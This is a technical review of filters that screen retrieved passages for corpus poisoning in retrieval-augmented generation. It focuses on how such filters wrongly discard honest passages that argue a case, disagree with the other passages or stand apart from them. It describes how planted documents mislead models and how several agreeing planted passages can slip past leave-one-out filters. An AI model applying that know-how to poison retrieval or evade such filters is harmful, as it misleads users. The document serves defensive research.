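# False positives when filtering retrieved documents: opinionated, out-of-distribution and disputed-fact passages

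## Poisoned documents and the filters that remove them

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches passages from a document collection and a language model uses them to answer a question. This gives the model access to material that is newer or more specialised than its training data, and products such as Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity rely on it. It also gives anyone who can add a document to the collection some influence over the answers. In corpus poisoning, an attacker plants false or misleading documents so that the system repeats them. Security researchers have responded with filters that discard suspicious passages after they are fetched and before the model writes its answer.

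A filter for poisoned documents will sometimes let a planted passage through and sometimes discard a legitimate one, which is a false positive. False positives get less attention than missed attacks, although they can make answers worse even when nobody is attacking. Passages that argue a case, differ from the other retrieved passages or take one side of a factual dispute are probably the most likely to be wrongly discarded.

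### From a question to an answer

Suppose someone asks a RAG system who the chief executive of OpenAI is. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) divides the process of answering into eight steps, grouped into a retrieval phase and a generation phase. An encoder turns the question into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A retriever compares this embedding with the stored embedding of every document in the collection and returns the k closest passages, commonly five or ten, which form the retrieved set. The system combines these passages and the question in a single prompt, and the language model answers from that prompt and what it learned in training.

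With q for the question, D for the collection, R for the retriever and G for the language model that generates the answer y, the whole process is two operations:

$$D_q = R(q, D), \qquad y = G(q, D_q)$$

A filter sits between them. It takes the retrieved set $D_q$ and passes a smaller set on to G.

A planted document gets in earlier, while the operator is building or updating the collection. Arzanipour and colleagues place the attack at their third step, where the system computes the document embeddings. From then on, the system treats the false document like any other. The retriever cannot be expected to remove it, because similarity to the question measures relevance, and a passage that names the wrong chief executive is just as relevant as one that names the right one.

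In the standard example, *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) planted five texts per target question among 2,681,468 clean ones and got the answer chosen in advance on 97% of the questions. The questions came from Natural Questions, a benchmark of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia. Many later tests of filters use the same benchmark.

An attacker can get a poisoned document into a collection by ordinary means, such as editing a Wikipedia page or posting fake news on a website from which the operator gathers text. An insider can add a file to a company's private store.

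### What a filter can go on

The dominant published defence against poisoning is to screen each retrieved document with a filter, according to Kumar and Sahaym (2026) in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*. There is no agreed way to classify these filters. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, sorts them into four groups. For studying false positives, it is more useful to group filters by the evidence they use, because that evidence determines which honest passages will look poisoned. A filter can judge a passage by its text, by its agreement with the other passages, or by how the answer changes when the passage is removed.

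Filters that examine a passage's text often compute perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a piece of text, on the assumption that doctored text reads oddly. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) combines perplexity with text similarity. According to Kumar and Sahaym, who rebuilt this filter for their own tests, it compares how predictable the two halves of a passage are, measures how close the passage is to the question, and flags the passage if either result is extreme compared with clean passages. Fluent falsehoods are hard to catch with perplexity. When Kumar and Sahaym applied a plain perplexity threshold to PoisonedRAG's Natural Questions passages, it caught none of them.

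Other defences rely on agreement between passages. If four of five retrieved passages name Sam Altman as OpenAI's CEO and the fifth names Tim Cook, the false answer that Zou and colleagues use as an illustration, the fifth stands out however it is written. ReliabilityRAG, one of the defences in Kumar and Sahaym's comparison, uses a model to detect contradictions between passages and keeps the largest set without any. RobustRAG, which Cheng and colleagues compare with their own filter, keeps every passage. The language model answers from each one separately, and a vote combines the answers. Both defences need genuine passages to outnumber planted ones, but five planted texts are enough to fill a retrieved set of five. Some clustering filters therefore treat passages as suspicious when they are too similar to each other instead.

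The remaining family, the output-change filter, measures how a passage affects the answer. The main example here is the Zero-Knowledge Inference Patch (ZKIP), the second layer of a larger defence in *RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026). The model answers once from the whole retrieved set, then again with each passage left out in turn (leave-one-out). ZKIP scores each passage by how much the answer and the model's uncertainty change without it, and discards the passage with the highest score. If the system has answered "Tim Cook", removing the planted passage should change the answer back to Sam Altman, while removing any one of the other four should change little.

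A planted passage must influence the answer to do any harm, so a filter that measures influence can work without a description of planted text, examples of poisoned passages or a list of correct answers. But an honest passage can change an answer too, and sometimes that is why it is worth retrieving.

(The name RAGuard is a trap for anyone searching the literature. Kumar and Sahaym count three works that use it: ZKIP's parent system, Cheng and colleagues' text-based filter, and a benchmark of misleading retrieval results. Pushkal Kumar is the first author of both *RAGuard* and *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, so some of the criticism of ZKIP's evaluation comes from close to home.)

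### Counting the errors

An invented test shows how the usual error rates work. Take 200 questions with five retrieved passages each. An attacker has planted one passage in the retrieved set of 100 questions, and the other 100 questions are clean. After the filter has run, the counts are these:

| Passages | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Poisoned | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign, attacked questions | 20 | 380 | 400 |
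| Benign, clean questions | 25 | 475 | 500 |

The miss rate is the share of poisoned passages that get through, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. The false-positive rate per passage is the share of benign passages that the filter removes, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Those 45 make up a third of the 135 passages the filter removed. The false-positive rate per query is the share of clean questions that lose at least one passage. If the 25 removals in the bottom row fell on 25 different questions, that rate is 25%. The same filter can therefore have a false-positive rate of 5% or 25% depending on the unit, so a rate reported without its unit is nearly useless.

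Names for these quantities vary. *GuardRAG* (2026), which presents another post-retrieval filter, reports the false-positive rate per passage as the "clean filtering rate" and one minus the miss rate as the "poisoned document filtering rate".

Most filters score each passage and discard those that score above a threshold. The operating point is the threshold a filter uses, together with the resulting error rates. A stricter threshold catches more poisoned passages but also discards more benign ones. The choice of threshold can matter more than the quality of the score. In one of Kumar and Sahaym's tests, a scorer of their own missed 32.1% of poisoned passages at a threshold that removed 5% of benign ones, and 98.6% at the threshold it was set to use. They also surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences and found that 12, including ZKIP's, gave no false-positive rate at the operating point.

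Kumar and colleagues instead report Recall@5 for ZKIP. For each question, a benchmark's makers mark one passage, the gold passage, as containing the correct answer. Recall@5 is the share of questions whose gold passage is among the top five. It reflects some false positives. Suppose that in the invented test the gold passage was in the retrieved set for 120 of the 200 questions, and that 8 of the 45 benign passages removed were gold. Recall@5 then falls from 0.60 to 0.56. Removing the other 37 benign passages doesn't affect the figure, even if several of them contained something the answer needed. A drop in Recall@5 is therefore a sign of false positives, but the absence of a drop is only weak evidence that there were none.

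Attack success rate, the other main measure in this literature, is also defined differently across papers. Zou and colleagues count the share of target questions that get the attacker's answer. Kumar and colleagues count an attack as successful when a poisoned document ranks above the gold one and also misleads the model, and they include only questions with a poisoned document among the retrieved candidates. Their attacks also differ from PoisonedRAG's, and on Natural Questions they succeeded at most 10.1% of the time without a defence. ZKIP's reduction of that rate to zero therefore cannot be compared with PoisonedRAG's 97%.

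### Honest passages that resemble planted ones

An opinionated passage argues for one view on a question that has no single accepted answer. For example, when someone asks whether cities should charge drivers to enter the centre, the retriever might return a newspaper column in favour of the charge along with four neutral explainers. The column may contain nothing false, but it pushes the answer in one direction, as a planted passage would.

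An out-of-distribution passage is legitimate but differs from the other retrieved passages in topic, style or content. For a question about how much coffee is safe to drink, the retrieved set might contain four general health articles and one specialist report on patients with liver disease, full of dosages and abbreviations. The term also covers passages unlike the data used to fit the filter. A threshold set on encyclopedia articles may be quite wrong for contracts or forum posts, even when all the retrieved passages are of the same type.

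A disputed-fact passage is an honest passage that takes one side of a disagreement between sources. For example, most reference works give the Nile as the world's longest river, but some measurements make the Amazon longer, depending on where the surveyors place its source. A passage that reports the Amazon figure may contradict the passages retrieved with it on a matter of fact, just as a lie would.

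An ambiguous question can put ordinary passages at risk of removal, because each reading of it has its own correct answer. For example, "Who won the World Cup in 2023?" could be about rugby, which South Africa won, men's cricket, which Australia won, or women's football, which Spain won. If four retrieved passages are about rugby and one is about cricket, the cricket passage disagrees with the majority and may well change the answer, even though all five are accurate and a good answer would mention both sports.

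In the limitations section of their July 2026 paper, Kumar and colleagues write that filtering on output change can flag benign documents that are opinionated or out-of-distribution, especially when the query is ambiguous or there is factual disagreement. They attribute the loss of Recall@5 they saw with ZKIP to these false positives, and suggest that "additional heuristics or weak supervision" could reduce them. A heuristic is a hand-written rule, such as one that checks a flagged passage's source before discarding it. Weak supervision means training on labels from imperfect rules or other models instead of careful human annotation. Their list of failure cases also includes a passage that contains a unique disambiguating fact, and they concede that on an ambiguous query the filter can remove the most informative passage in the set.

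Kumar and colleagues offer this diagnosis and suggestion without testing either experimentally. They neither name nor test a particular heuristic, and they train nothing on weak labels; the classifiers in their appendix learned from passages already marked as poisoned or clean. They also don't sort the wrongly removed passages by kind. The drop in Recall@5 shows that some gold passages went missing, which is compatible with their explanation but doesn't establish that those passages were opinionated or unusual. The evidence is even weaker for opinionated passages, because they tested ZKIP on Natural Questions, where the questions are mostly factual, and put attacks on questions of opinion outside the scope of the paper. A column arguing for a policy would therefore seldom have come up.

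## Scoring a passage by how the answer changes without it

ZKIP compares the model's answers only with each other, never with a correct answer. (The abstract of a 2025 workshop version by Kumar and colleagues describes the filter as measuring a passage's influence on the correctness of the answer, which would require knowing the correct one. The 2026 version doesn't work that way.)

### The calculation

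A model answers a question $q$ using a set $D$ of $k$ retrieved passages, $d_1$ to $d_k$. Let $y^{all}$ be its answer from the full set and $y^{-i}$ be the leave-one-out answer, which it gives when passage $d_i$ is removed. The passage scores are calculated from these $k+1$ answers and the probabilities that the model assigned to their tokens, the words and word fragments it generates one at a time.

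The first quantity is answer stability. A small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns each answer into a vector h, and the stability of passage $d_i$ is the cosine between two of these vectors:

$$s_i = \cos\big(h(y^{all}),\, h(y^{-i})\big)$$

Two identical answers give a stability of 1, and answers further apart in meaning give lower values. The cosine is a rough measure of whether the facts have changed. Kumar and colleagues concede that it may barely move when a planted passage changes a date by one year. A longer or reworded answer can also lower it when the facts stay the same. Kumar and colleagues ran the generator, GPT-4o-mini, at a temperature of 0.2, so the same passages can produce slightly different answers on different runs, which adds some noise to the score.

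The second quantity, the entropy differential, concerns the model's uncertainty. Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one answer, and it grows as the probability spreads over more of them:

$$H(q, D) = -\sum_y p(y \mid q, D)\,\log p(y \mid q, D), \qquad \Delta H_i = H(q, D) - H(q, D \setminus \{d_i\})$$

A positive $\Delta H_i$ means that the model is less uncertain without the passage.

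The sum runs over every possible answer, which is impossible to compute, so Kumar and colleagues use only the answer the model generated. They convert its token log-probabilities to "normalized pseudo-probabilities" and take the entropy of those, but they don't give a formula for the conversion. If it means dividing each token's probability by the total, a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.99 would become 0.50 and 0.50, with an entropy of 0.69. A less confident answer with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.33 would become 0.75 and 0.25, with an entropy of 0.56. The more confident answer would get the higher entropy, and long answers would tend to get higher values than short ones regardless of confidence. Anyone rebuilding ZKIP should check this step in the released code or use a simpler measure, such as the average negative log-probability per token.

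The anomaly score combines the two quantities:

$$A_i = (1 - s_i) + \lambda\,[\Delta H_i]_+, \qquad \lambda = 0.5$$

The brackets with the plus sign replace a negative value with zero. A passage's score therefore rises if the model is more certain without it, but doesn't fall if the model is less certain. The model then writes its final answer without the highest-scoring passage.

### A poisoned query, worked through

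Return to the question about OpenAI's chief executive, with its one planted passage and four honest ones, and suppose the model answers "Tim Cook" from the full set. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Passage removed | Stability $s_i$ | $\Delta H_i$ | Score $A_i$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Planted passage | 0.50 | +0.30 | 0.65 |
| Honest, repeats the others | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Honest, repeats the others | 0.98 | −0.05 | 0.02 |
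| Honest, adds some background | 0.95 | +0.02 | 0.06 |
| Honest, repeats the others | 0.96 | −0.10 | 0.04 |

The planted passage scores 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.65. The honest passages score about 0.06, because removing one changes only the answer's wording. The gap is wide enough that any sensible rule would pick out the planted passage.

### Highest score or threshold

According to Kumar and colleagues, ZKIP removed the single highest-scoring passage in their main experiments. Elsewhere in the paper they write as though a passage must also exceed a threshold, but they never give its value. They mention a threshold in the caption of their worked diagram and in a proposed time-saving shortcut, and their list of failures includes a case in which the filter flags no passage.

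Suppose a query retrieves five unpoisoned passages that all name Altman and score between 0.02 and 0.06. A threshold of 0.30 would keep all five. The highest-score rule would discard the passage with 0.06, because it always discards one passage. On clean queries, that rule has a false-positive rate of 100% per query and, with five passages, 20% per passage.

Most of those removals would do little harm, because the other passages contain the same information, but removing an honest passage is harmful when the answer depends on it. If ZKIP removes only passage $d_i$, the final answer is $y^{-i}$, which the model has already generated. So whenever the entropy term is zero, the highest-score rule selects the leave-one-out answer that is least like the answer from the full evidence. That choice is reasonable only under attack. A threshold would avoid it on queries where no passage has much influence,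 but would still discard an honest passage that scored above the threshold.

It is unclear which removal rule produced the published figures. With one retriever, Recall@5 was identical to three decimal places with and without ZKIP, which would be unlikely if the filter had removed a passage for each of 1,000 queries. Perhaps the code applied a threshold or ran the filter on only some queries. The removal rule is the first thing to check in the released code.

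### What it costs

ZKIP needs k+1 generations per query for k passages, so six with five passages and eleven with ten. An operator who runs the model locally can generate the k leave-one-out answers in one batch, which cuts the waiting time to about that of two generations. An operator who pays per call still pays for all k+1.

Kumar and colleagues also suggest testing only a random half of the passages, but they haven't measured how this affects accuracy. A planted passage outside the chosen half would get no score. Their other shortcut is to stop once a passage's score exceeds the threshold by some margin, which makes no sense under the highest-score rule because that rule requires scoring every passage.

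ZKIP is described as a black-box method, meaning that it needs no access to the model's internals. It does need token probabilities as well as text. If a provider returns only text, only the stability term can be computed.

### The defence result

The main test used 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, five passages per question and a single random seed for each condition. Kumar and colleagues created the poisoned passages by having a language model rewrite gold passages to add false statements, reverse key facts or insert misleading reasoning. At most one of the five retrieved passages was poisoned. They tested ZKIP on passages from two embedding-based retrievers, one trained on clean passages and one trained to rank poisoned rewrites below the originals.

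At 10% poisoning, ZKIP reduced attack success from 0.101 to 0.000 for the first retriever and from 0.072 to 0.000 for the second. At 30% poisoning, it reduced attack success from 0.053 and 0.068 to 0.000. The researchers didn't test ZKIP at 5% or 20% poisoning, and they hadn't completed the ZKIP runs on their second dataset, the medical collection NFCorpus.

These zeros come from few attacks. At 10% poisoning, only 69 queries had a poisoned passage among the retrieved candidates, so 0.101 and 0.072 correspond to seven and five successful attacks. Zero successes in 69 attempts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 4%. The seven attacks that worked before ZKIP was applied are a better test of the filter, but they are a tiny sample. A filter that missed one in three such attacks would still have about a 6% chance of stopping all seven. The evidence at 30%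 poisoning is somewhat stronger, with 190 queries that had a poisoned passage and ten and thirteen successful attacks to stop.

So ZKIP probably removes many single planted passages of this kind. Its performance against stronger attacks is unknown. Kumar and colleagues note that their rewrites are less strongly optimised than PoisonedRAG's texts, and list a test against PoisonedRAG among their highest priorities.

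### Planted passages that agree

ZKIP does worst when several passages support the same false answer, as PoisonedRAG's five texts per question do. Suppose two of the five retrieved passages name Tim Cook. If either one is removed, the model still answers "Tim Cook" because the other remains, so both score near 0.03. A legitimate passage that slightly affects the wording might then have the highest score. The highest-score rule would discard that passage and a threshold would discard nothing, but the model would give the false answer in both cases.

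Kumar and colleagues call this the central known weakness of the method. They propose removing the top-scoring passage, scoring the remaining passages again, and removing another if its score exceeds a stricter threshold. With five passages, this takes up to ten generations for two removals and thirteen for three. They have written code to test this but have reported no results.

The remedy looks doubtful. According to the paper, removing the first planted passage makes the influence of the others visible. But ZKIP has to find that first passage using the same scores that the agreement has flattened. If it removes an honest passage instead, the second round starts from a worse position than the first, with two planted passages in four rather than two in five.

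Scores also become uninformative when the model can't answer from any of the passages, so it guesses. Its answers then all differ, every passage scores high, and the filter removes passages more or less at random. This may not be rare, since in the 10% condition the retriever trained on clean passages found the gold passage for only about a quarter of the questions. The model could sometimes have answered the others from different passages or from its training.

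### Influence is not guilt

Leave-one-out comes from attribution, the study of how much each input contributed to a model's output. LIME and SHAP, two widely used explanation methods, likewise change the inputs and measure how the output changes. An attribution score doesn't distinguish a gold passage from a poisoned one, since both may have a large effect on the answer. Kumar and colleagues say that ZKIP instead measures which passage's removal makes the model "more stable or less uncertain".

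ZKIP's formula only partly supports this. The stability term $s_i$ measures how far the answer moved using cosine similarity, which is the same in both directions. If removing a planted passage changes "Tim Cook" to "Sam Altman", and removing a gold passage on another query changes "Sam Altman" to "Tim Cook", the two passages get the same $s_i$. On its own, $1 - s_i$ is an ordinary attribution score. Only the entropy term depends on the direction of the change, so ZKIP's ability to tell poison from useful evidence depends on planted passages making the model less certain.

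It is unclear whether planted passages make the model less certain. *When Context Bites* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. It tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions from the 2Wiki benchmark, which require combining several documents, with either five clean passages or the same set with two replaced by PoisonedRAG texts. With the poisoned set, the model assigned higher average probabilities to its tokens, and its answers varied less over ten runs. If the same holds when a single planted passage is removed, $\Delta H_i$ will be negative, the formula will set it to zero, and the planted passage will get no extra points. This is an extrapolation, because the paper compared poisoned sets with clean ones and didn't remove passages one by one.

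Evidence for ZKIP's assumption comes from *Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems* (Levi, 2026), a small preliminary study that used the same Llama model and PoisonedRAG texts for 100 questions from HotpotQA, another multi-document benchmark. An entropy-based uncertainty score fell outside its normal range in 2,010 of 2,496 poisoned cases (about 81%), which Levi attributes to higher uncertainty. However, the statistical test counted unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones, so the detection rate doesn't show whether the score rose or fell. Levi also leaves a proper measurement of false positives to later work.

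Testing each term of the score alone could settle part of this, but Kumar and colleagues have only planned that experiment, not finished it. In a simple classifier they fitted to labelled passages, the entropy differential mattered less than answer stability. They also acknowledge that a fluent, confident falsehood may produce only a small $\Delta H_i$. For now, the safest interpretation of a high ZKIP score is that the passage had a large effect on the answer.

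### Two other ways to measure influence

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds passages one at a time instead of removing them. A separate encoder, which need not be related to the model that answers, processes the question alone and produces a hidden state $h_0$, a long list of internal values. It then processes the question with passage $i$ and produces $h_i$. The shift $h_i - h_0$ represents the passage's effect. RAGSentinel drops the dimensions that barely change, shortens unusually large shifts and subtracts the average shift, which mostly reflects the passages' shared topic.

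The filter then finds the geometric median of what remains, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the passages. A minority of planted passages can't pull this point very far. Each passage's score combines how much its direction differs from the median's with its distance from its nearest neighbours. The filter keeps passages inside a radius that it recalculates for each query, but never more than half of the retrieved set, rounded up.

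RAGSentinel measures each passage without the others present, so two planted passages can't mask each other as they can in ZKIP. It also keeps a passage with a strong effect if that passage shifts the answer in the same direction as the majority. But the method needs honest passages to be in the majority and to resemble each other. Quan and colleagues prove that it then removes every planted passage, provided that the planted passages are far enough from the honest ones in the encoder's representation. Honest sources that disagree could fail to resemble each other even without an attack.

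In tests with ten passages per question, one of them planted, RAGSentinel reduced PoisonedRAG's success on Natural Questions from 38% to 3% with Llama-3.1-8B. With Mistral-7B, attack success stayed below 14% on all three benchmarks when two passages were planted, but accuracy on Natural Questions fell to 31% with five, when the planted passages were no longer a minority. The method requires k+1 encoder passes but only one generation, and it took about twice as long per query as running without a defence.

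The filter limits how many passages it keeps, so with ten retrieved passages it discards at least five, even if all ten are honest. Quan and colleagues count a false positive only when an honest passage falls outside the radius, so their rate leaves out honest passages that the limit removes. Without any attack, accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B fell from 78% to 71% on Natural Questions and from 86% to 72% on MS-MARCO, a benchmark built from search-engine questions. With Mistral-7B, accuracy on MS-MARCO stayed at 82%, so the loss varies a good deal by model.

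Token influence attribution, the other alternative, measures the influence of single words and phrases. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) call their version TRACE in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*. For each passage, it calculates how strongly a small change to each token would affect the probability that the model begins "Yes, the answer is:". This requires the model's gradients, which ordinary commercial interfaces don't provide. TRACE takes the five most influential tokens from each passage, leaves out punctuation, common words and words from the question, and joins neighbouring tokens into phrases. A phrase that recurs in enough passages becomes a candidate for the attacker's answer. TRACE then repeats the calculation with that phrase as the target, and raises an alarm if the same influential tokens again recur across passages.

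TRACE's alarm applies to the whole retrieved set, not a particular passage. It also responds to the agreement that defeats ZKIP. Chen and colleagues planted five passages per question and retrieved five. At a balanced setting, TRACE detected about 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on about 13% of clean queries, averaged over three models and three benchmarks.

Clean passages can also agree with each other. Chen and colleagues collected 17 clean retrieved sets in which at least three passages directly supported the correct answer. At the same balanced setting, TRACE raised a false alarm in 39% of its runs on these sets, and in most of those cases it identified the correct answer as the attacker's.

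## Why benign passages are flagged

The case for ZKIP depends on a claim about honest passages. According to Kumar and colleagues, "only the poison's removal stabilizes the answer and reduces uncertainty". If that were true, honest passages would rarely score high. It is easy to think of honest passages for which it is false. Each of the three below arrives with four ordinary passages on the same subject, and the numbers are invented:

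| Honest passage | Stability $s_i$ | $\Delta H_i$ | Score $A_i$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unique fact: laptops have a shorter return period than other goods | 0.45 | −0.30 | 0.55 |
| Opinion: a column in favour of charging drivers to enter the city centre | 0.60 | +0.30 | 0.55 |
| Disputed fact: a survey that makes the Amazon longer than the Nile | 0.55 | +0.40 | 0.65 |

The planted "Tim Cook" passage in the earlier example also scored 0.65, so any threshold that removes it also removes the Amazon survey. A threshold of 0.50 would remove all three, as would the highest-score rule if the four passages around each have little effect on the answer.

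### Helpful passages get no credit

Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant how long they have to return a laptop. Four passages describe the general 30-day policy and mention exceptions without listing them. The fifth gives a 14-day limit for laptops. The model confidently answers "14 days" when it has all five passages, but answers "30 days" less confidently when the fifth is removed.

Leaving out the fifth passage changes the answer, which adds 0.55 to the passage's score even though the new answer is worse. The model is also less certain without the passage, but this doesn't reduce the score because the formula sets the negative $\Delta H_i$ to zero. ZKIP therefore removes the passage, and the assistant gives the customer a deadline that is 16 days too late.

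Counting negative values would reduce this passage's score from 0.55 to 0.40. It would also reduce the score of any planted passage that makes the model more certain, and misleading text often seems to do that. Ren and colleagues saw this with PoisonedRAG's texts, and *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (2025) reports a similar pattern for retrieved text in general. When retrieval changed an answer for the worse, uncertainty should have risen, but predictive entropy, the standard measure that ZKIP's entropy term resembles, fell in all nine of the paper's comparisons. So did semantic entropy, which treats differently worded answers as one if they mean the same thing. Counting negative values would therefore probably help successful attacks as well as good passages.

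ZKIP's $s_i$ doesn't measure the other half of the claim, that removing a poisoned passage stabilises the answer, because it only compares two answers once. To measure stability, a filter would have to remove one passage, then remove others in turn and check whether the new answers agreed with each other more than the old ones did.

### Honest disagreement looks like confusion

When two honest sources disagree, removing either one can make the model more certain. The effect is easy to calculate if the filter measures entropy over whole answers, as ZKIP's formula intends. The probabilities here are invented:

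| Passages that take a side | Passage removed | Nile/Amazon split before | Split after | $\Delta H_i$ |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One Nile, one Amazon | Nile | 50/50 | 10/90 | +0.37 |
| One Nile, one Amazon | Amazon | 50/50 | 90/10 | +0.37 |
| Four Nile, one Amazon | Amazon | 80/20 | 97/3 | +0.37 |
| Four Nile, one Amazon | One Nile | 80/20 | 75/25 | −0.06 |

With one passage on each side of a dispute, the entropy term adds about 0.18 to both scores. With four against one, it raises only the dissenting passage's score, because removing one of the four makes the disagreement slightly more even. All these passages are benign, yet removing one can reduce the model's uncertainty, which Kumar and colleagues say happens only when a poisoned passage is removed.

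When the evidence in a dispute is evenly balanced, the stability term can reverse the model's answer. Suppose the model answers "the Nile". Removing the Amazon passage leaves that answer unchanged, while removing the Nile passage changes it to "the Amazon". The Nile passage therefore gets the higher score, so the filter discards the passage that had more influence on the answer, and the final answer becomes "the Amazon".

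When four passages agree and one disagrees, the one that disagrees is at risk of being flagged mainly if the model uses it in its answer. The Amazon survey in the first table has a stability of 0.55 because the full answer mentions both rivers and the answer without the survey mentions only the Nile. If the model had ignored the survey, removing it would not have changed the answer, and only the entropy term could have raised its score. An output-change filter will therefore remove more benign passages in a system that reports disagreements properly than in one that always repeats the majority view.

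### Opinions and ambiguous questions

A model's answers to questions of opinion depend heavily on the text in its prompt. *MillStone* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) tested this, without an attacker, using neutrally worded questions on 107 American debates. The debates and the human-written arguments for each side came from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website. In one condition, all the arguments in the prompt favoured the same side. In another, three favoured one side and one favoured the other.

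Comparing those conditions approximates a leave-one-out test of a single opinionated passage, although the remaining arguments weren't always the same. With only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, 100% of Llama 3.1 405B's answers opposed the law. When one argument supported the law, that fell to 6.7%. If a filter tested the supporting argument by removing it, most answers would reverse. For eight of the nine models, a single opposing argument moved the model's position by more than 50% on at least one issue.

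Not every opinionated passage has this much influence. Triedman and Shmatikov found that in 38.6% of model-issue combinations, the model took the same side at least 95% of the time before reading any arguments. Each of the five models tested on all 107 debates had issues on which even one-sided arguments had no effect. The models also had to choose between two positions, which turns a change of emphasis into a complete reversal. A free-form answer about congestion charges would probably change less, and the 0.60 in the first table is based on that assumption.

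Some of the variation comes from the models rather than the passages. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) compared models' answers to reworded and related questions, and found the answers much less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as national parks. On related questions, Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics as on controversial ones, while GPT-4o was only about 17% more consistent.

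Even a little random variation matters for ZKIP, because the filter compares the full answer with five leave-one-out answers, each generated with one passage missing. Suppose that on a clean question of opinion, 5% of runs come out on the opposite side by chance, whatever the passages. The chance that at least one leave-one-out answer disagrees with the full answer is then 26%. If 30% of runs come out on the opposite side, the chance rises to 88%. The filter attributes the difference to whichever passage was missing from that run. An operator can check for this with little extra compute by generating the full answer several times and measuring how much it varies.

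Kumar and colleagues accept that answers to subjective questions will vary when passages are removed, even if none is poisoned. They expect the same for questions that require several steps of reasoning and for open-ended writing tasks. In those last two cases, the passages at risk of being flagged needn't be opinionated. If an answer requires one fact from each of three passages, removing any of the three makes the answer wrong or incomplete.

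When a question is ambiguous, one of its correct answers may depend on a single passage. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, a set of 500 such questions with an average of 2.2 valid answers each. Between one and three documents support each valid answer, and up to two more contain deliberate misinformation. The main example is a question about when Michael Jordan was born. The basketball player was born in 1963 and the Berkeley professor in 1956, but only one of the documents mentions the professor, and another gives a false year, 1998.

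A good answer gives both birth years and says which person each belongs to. Removing the document about the professor removes half of that answer and probably makes the model more certain, because only one person is left. Both changes raise the document's score. If the model had given only 1963 in the first place, removing the document would have changed little and its score would have been close to zero. Wang and colleagues warn that methods designed to choose one correct answer may fail on ambiguous questions. An output-change filter can have the same result when it removes the most influential passage, even though it doesn't explicitly choose an answer.

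### Which passages sway a model

If a filter removes influential passages, whatever makes a benign passage influential also makes it more likely to be removed. Relevance to the question seems to affect influence most. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected real web pages that gave opposite answers to contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed a model one paragraph for each side, told it to use only that text, and recorded which paragraph its answer followed. They then edited the paragraphs to see which changes affected the model's answer.

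Adding the sentence "The following text is about the question", followed by the question, made a paragraph win substantially more often. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had little effect or a slightly negative one. A passage that addresses the user's question directly is therefore likely to score higher than one that gives the same information from another angle. This is a problem because retrievers are supposed to find direct answers. The experiment used models from 2023, and for GPT-4 the paragraph's similarity to the question didn't predict which side won.

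Some evidence suggests that wording affects whether a model accepts a passage that contradicts what it already knows. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) presented 16 models with 3,462 false statements in 19 styles, such as "Remember that London is the capital of France", and checked whether the models then accepted them. Across the 16 models, commands, formal language, appeals to authority and emotional appeals were more persuasive than average, while expressions of doubt and reports of someone else's belief were less persuasive.

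These results don't necessarily conflict with Wan and colleagues' findings, because the two studies tested different things. Du and colleagues set a single sentence against the model's memory, whereas Wan and colleagues set two long paragraphs against each other and told the model to rely on them. But the newer study suggests that a confident column influences the model more than a careful article with the same conclusion. If so, an output-change filter is more likely to remove the column. The same bias applies to a safety notice written as a command or a regulation written in formal language, so it doesn't only affect passages that overstate their case.

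A passage's named source can also affect how much it influences the answer. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models conflicting facts about invented people, places and products, so the models had no prior knowledge of them. All 13 preferred information with a named source to information without one. Eleven preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. The test measured which of two answers a model chose, not ZKIP scores. But if the prompt includes source names, a dissenting passage from a government agency should change the answer more than the same passage from an anonymous user, and ZKIP would then give the agency's passage the higher score.

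Repeating information from the less credible source could reverse the models' preference for the more credible one. Repetition also protects an honest passage from the filter, because removing one copy doesn't change the answer. An honest passage is most likely to be flagged when no other passage in the set contains its information.

### Unlike the other passages, the model or the fitting data

Kumar and colleagues name out-of-distribution passages as a cause of false positives but don't specify which distribution they mean. At least three are possible, and they affect an output-change score differently.

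ZKIP's anomaly score doesn't measure how much a passage differs from the rest of the retrieved set. Kumar and colleagues calculated how far each passage's embedding lay from the others, but they used the result only in their supervised classifiers. A specialist report with strange vocabulary will score near zero if the model ignores it, and high if it contributes something to the answer that the other four passages don't. In the coffee example, the report on liver disease is at risk of being flagged if the model adds a warning for liver patients to its answer. The dosages in the report don't put it at risk by themselves. RAGSentinel, by contrast, compares each passage's effect with the effects of the others, so an unusual passage can stand out even if it wouldn't have changed the answer.

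A passage can also differ from what the model learned in training, and this does affect the score. *Accommodate Knowledge Conflicts in Retrieval-augmented LLMs* (2025) distinguishes conflicting information, which contradicts the model's knowledge, from supplementary information, which is new to it. Both can produce a false positive. If a passage reporting that a law changed last month is removed, the model may answer from the old law. If a passage describing a product the model has never encountered is removed, the model may guess. In both cases, the answer changes a great deal because the passage supplied useful information that the model lacked.

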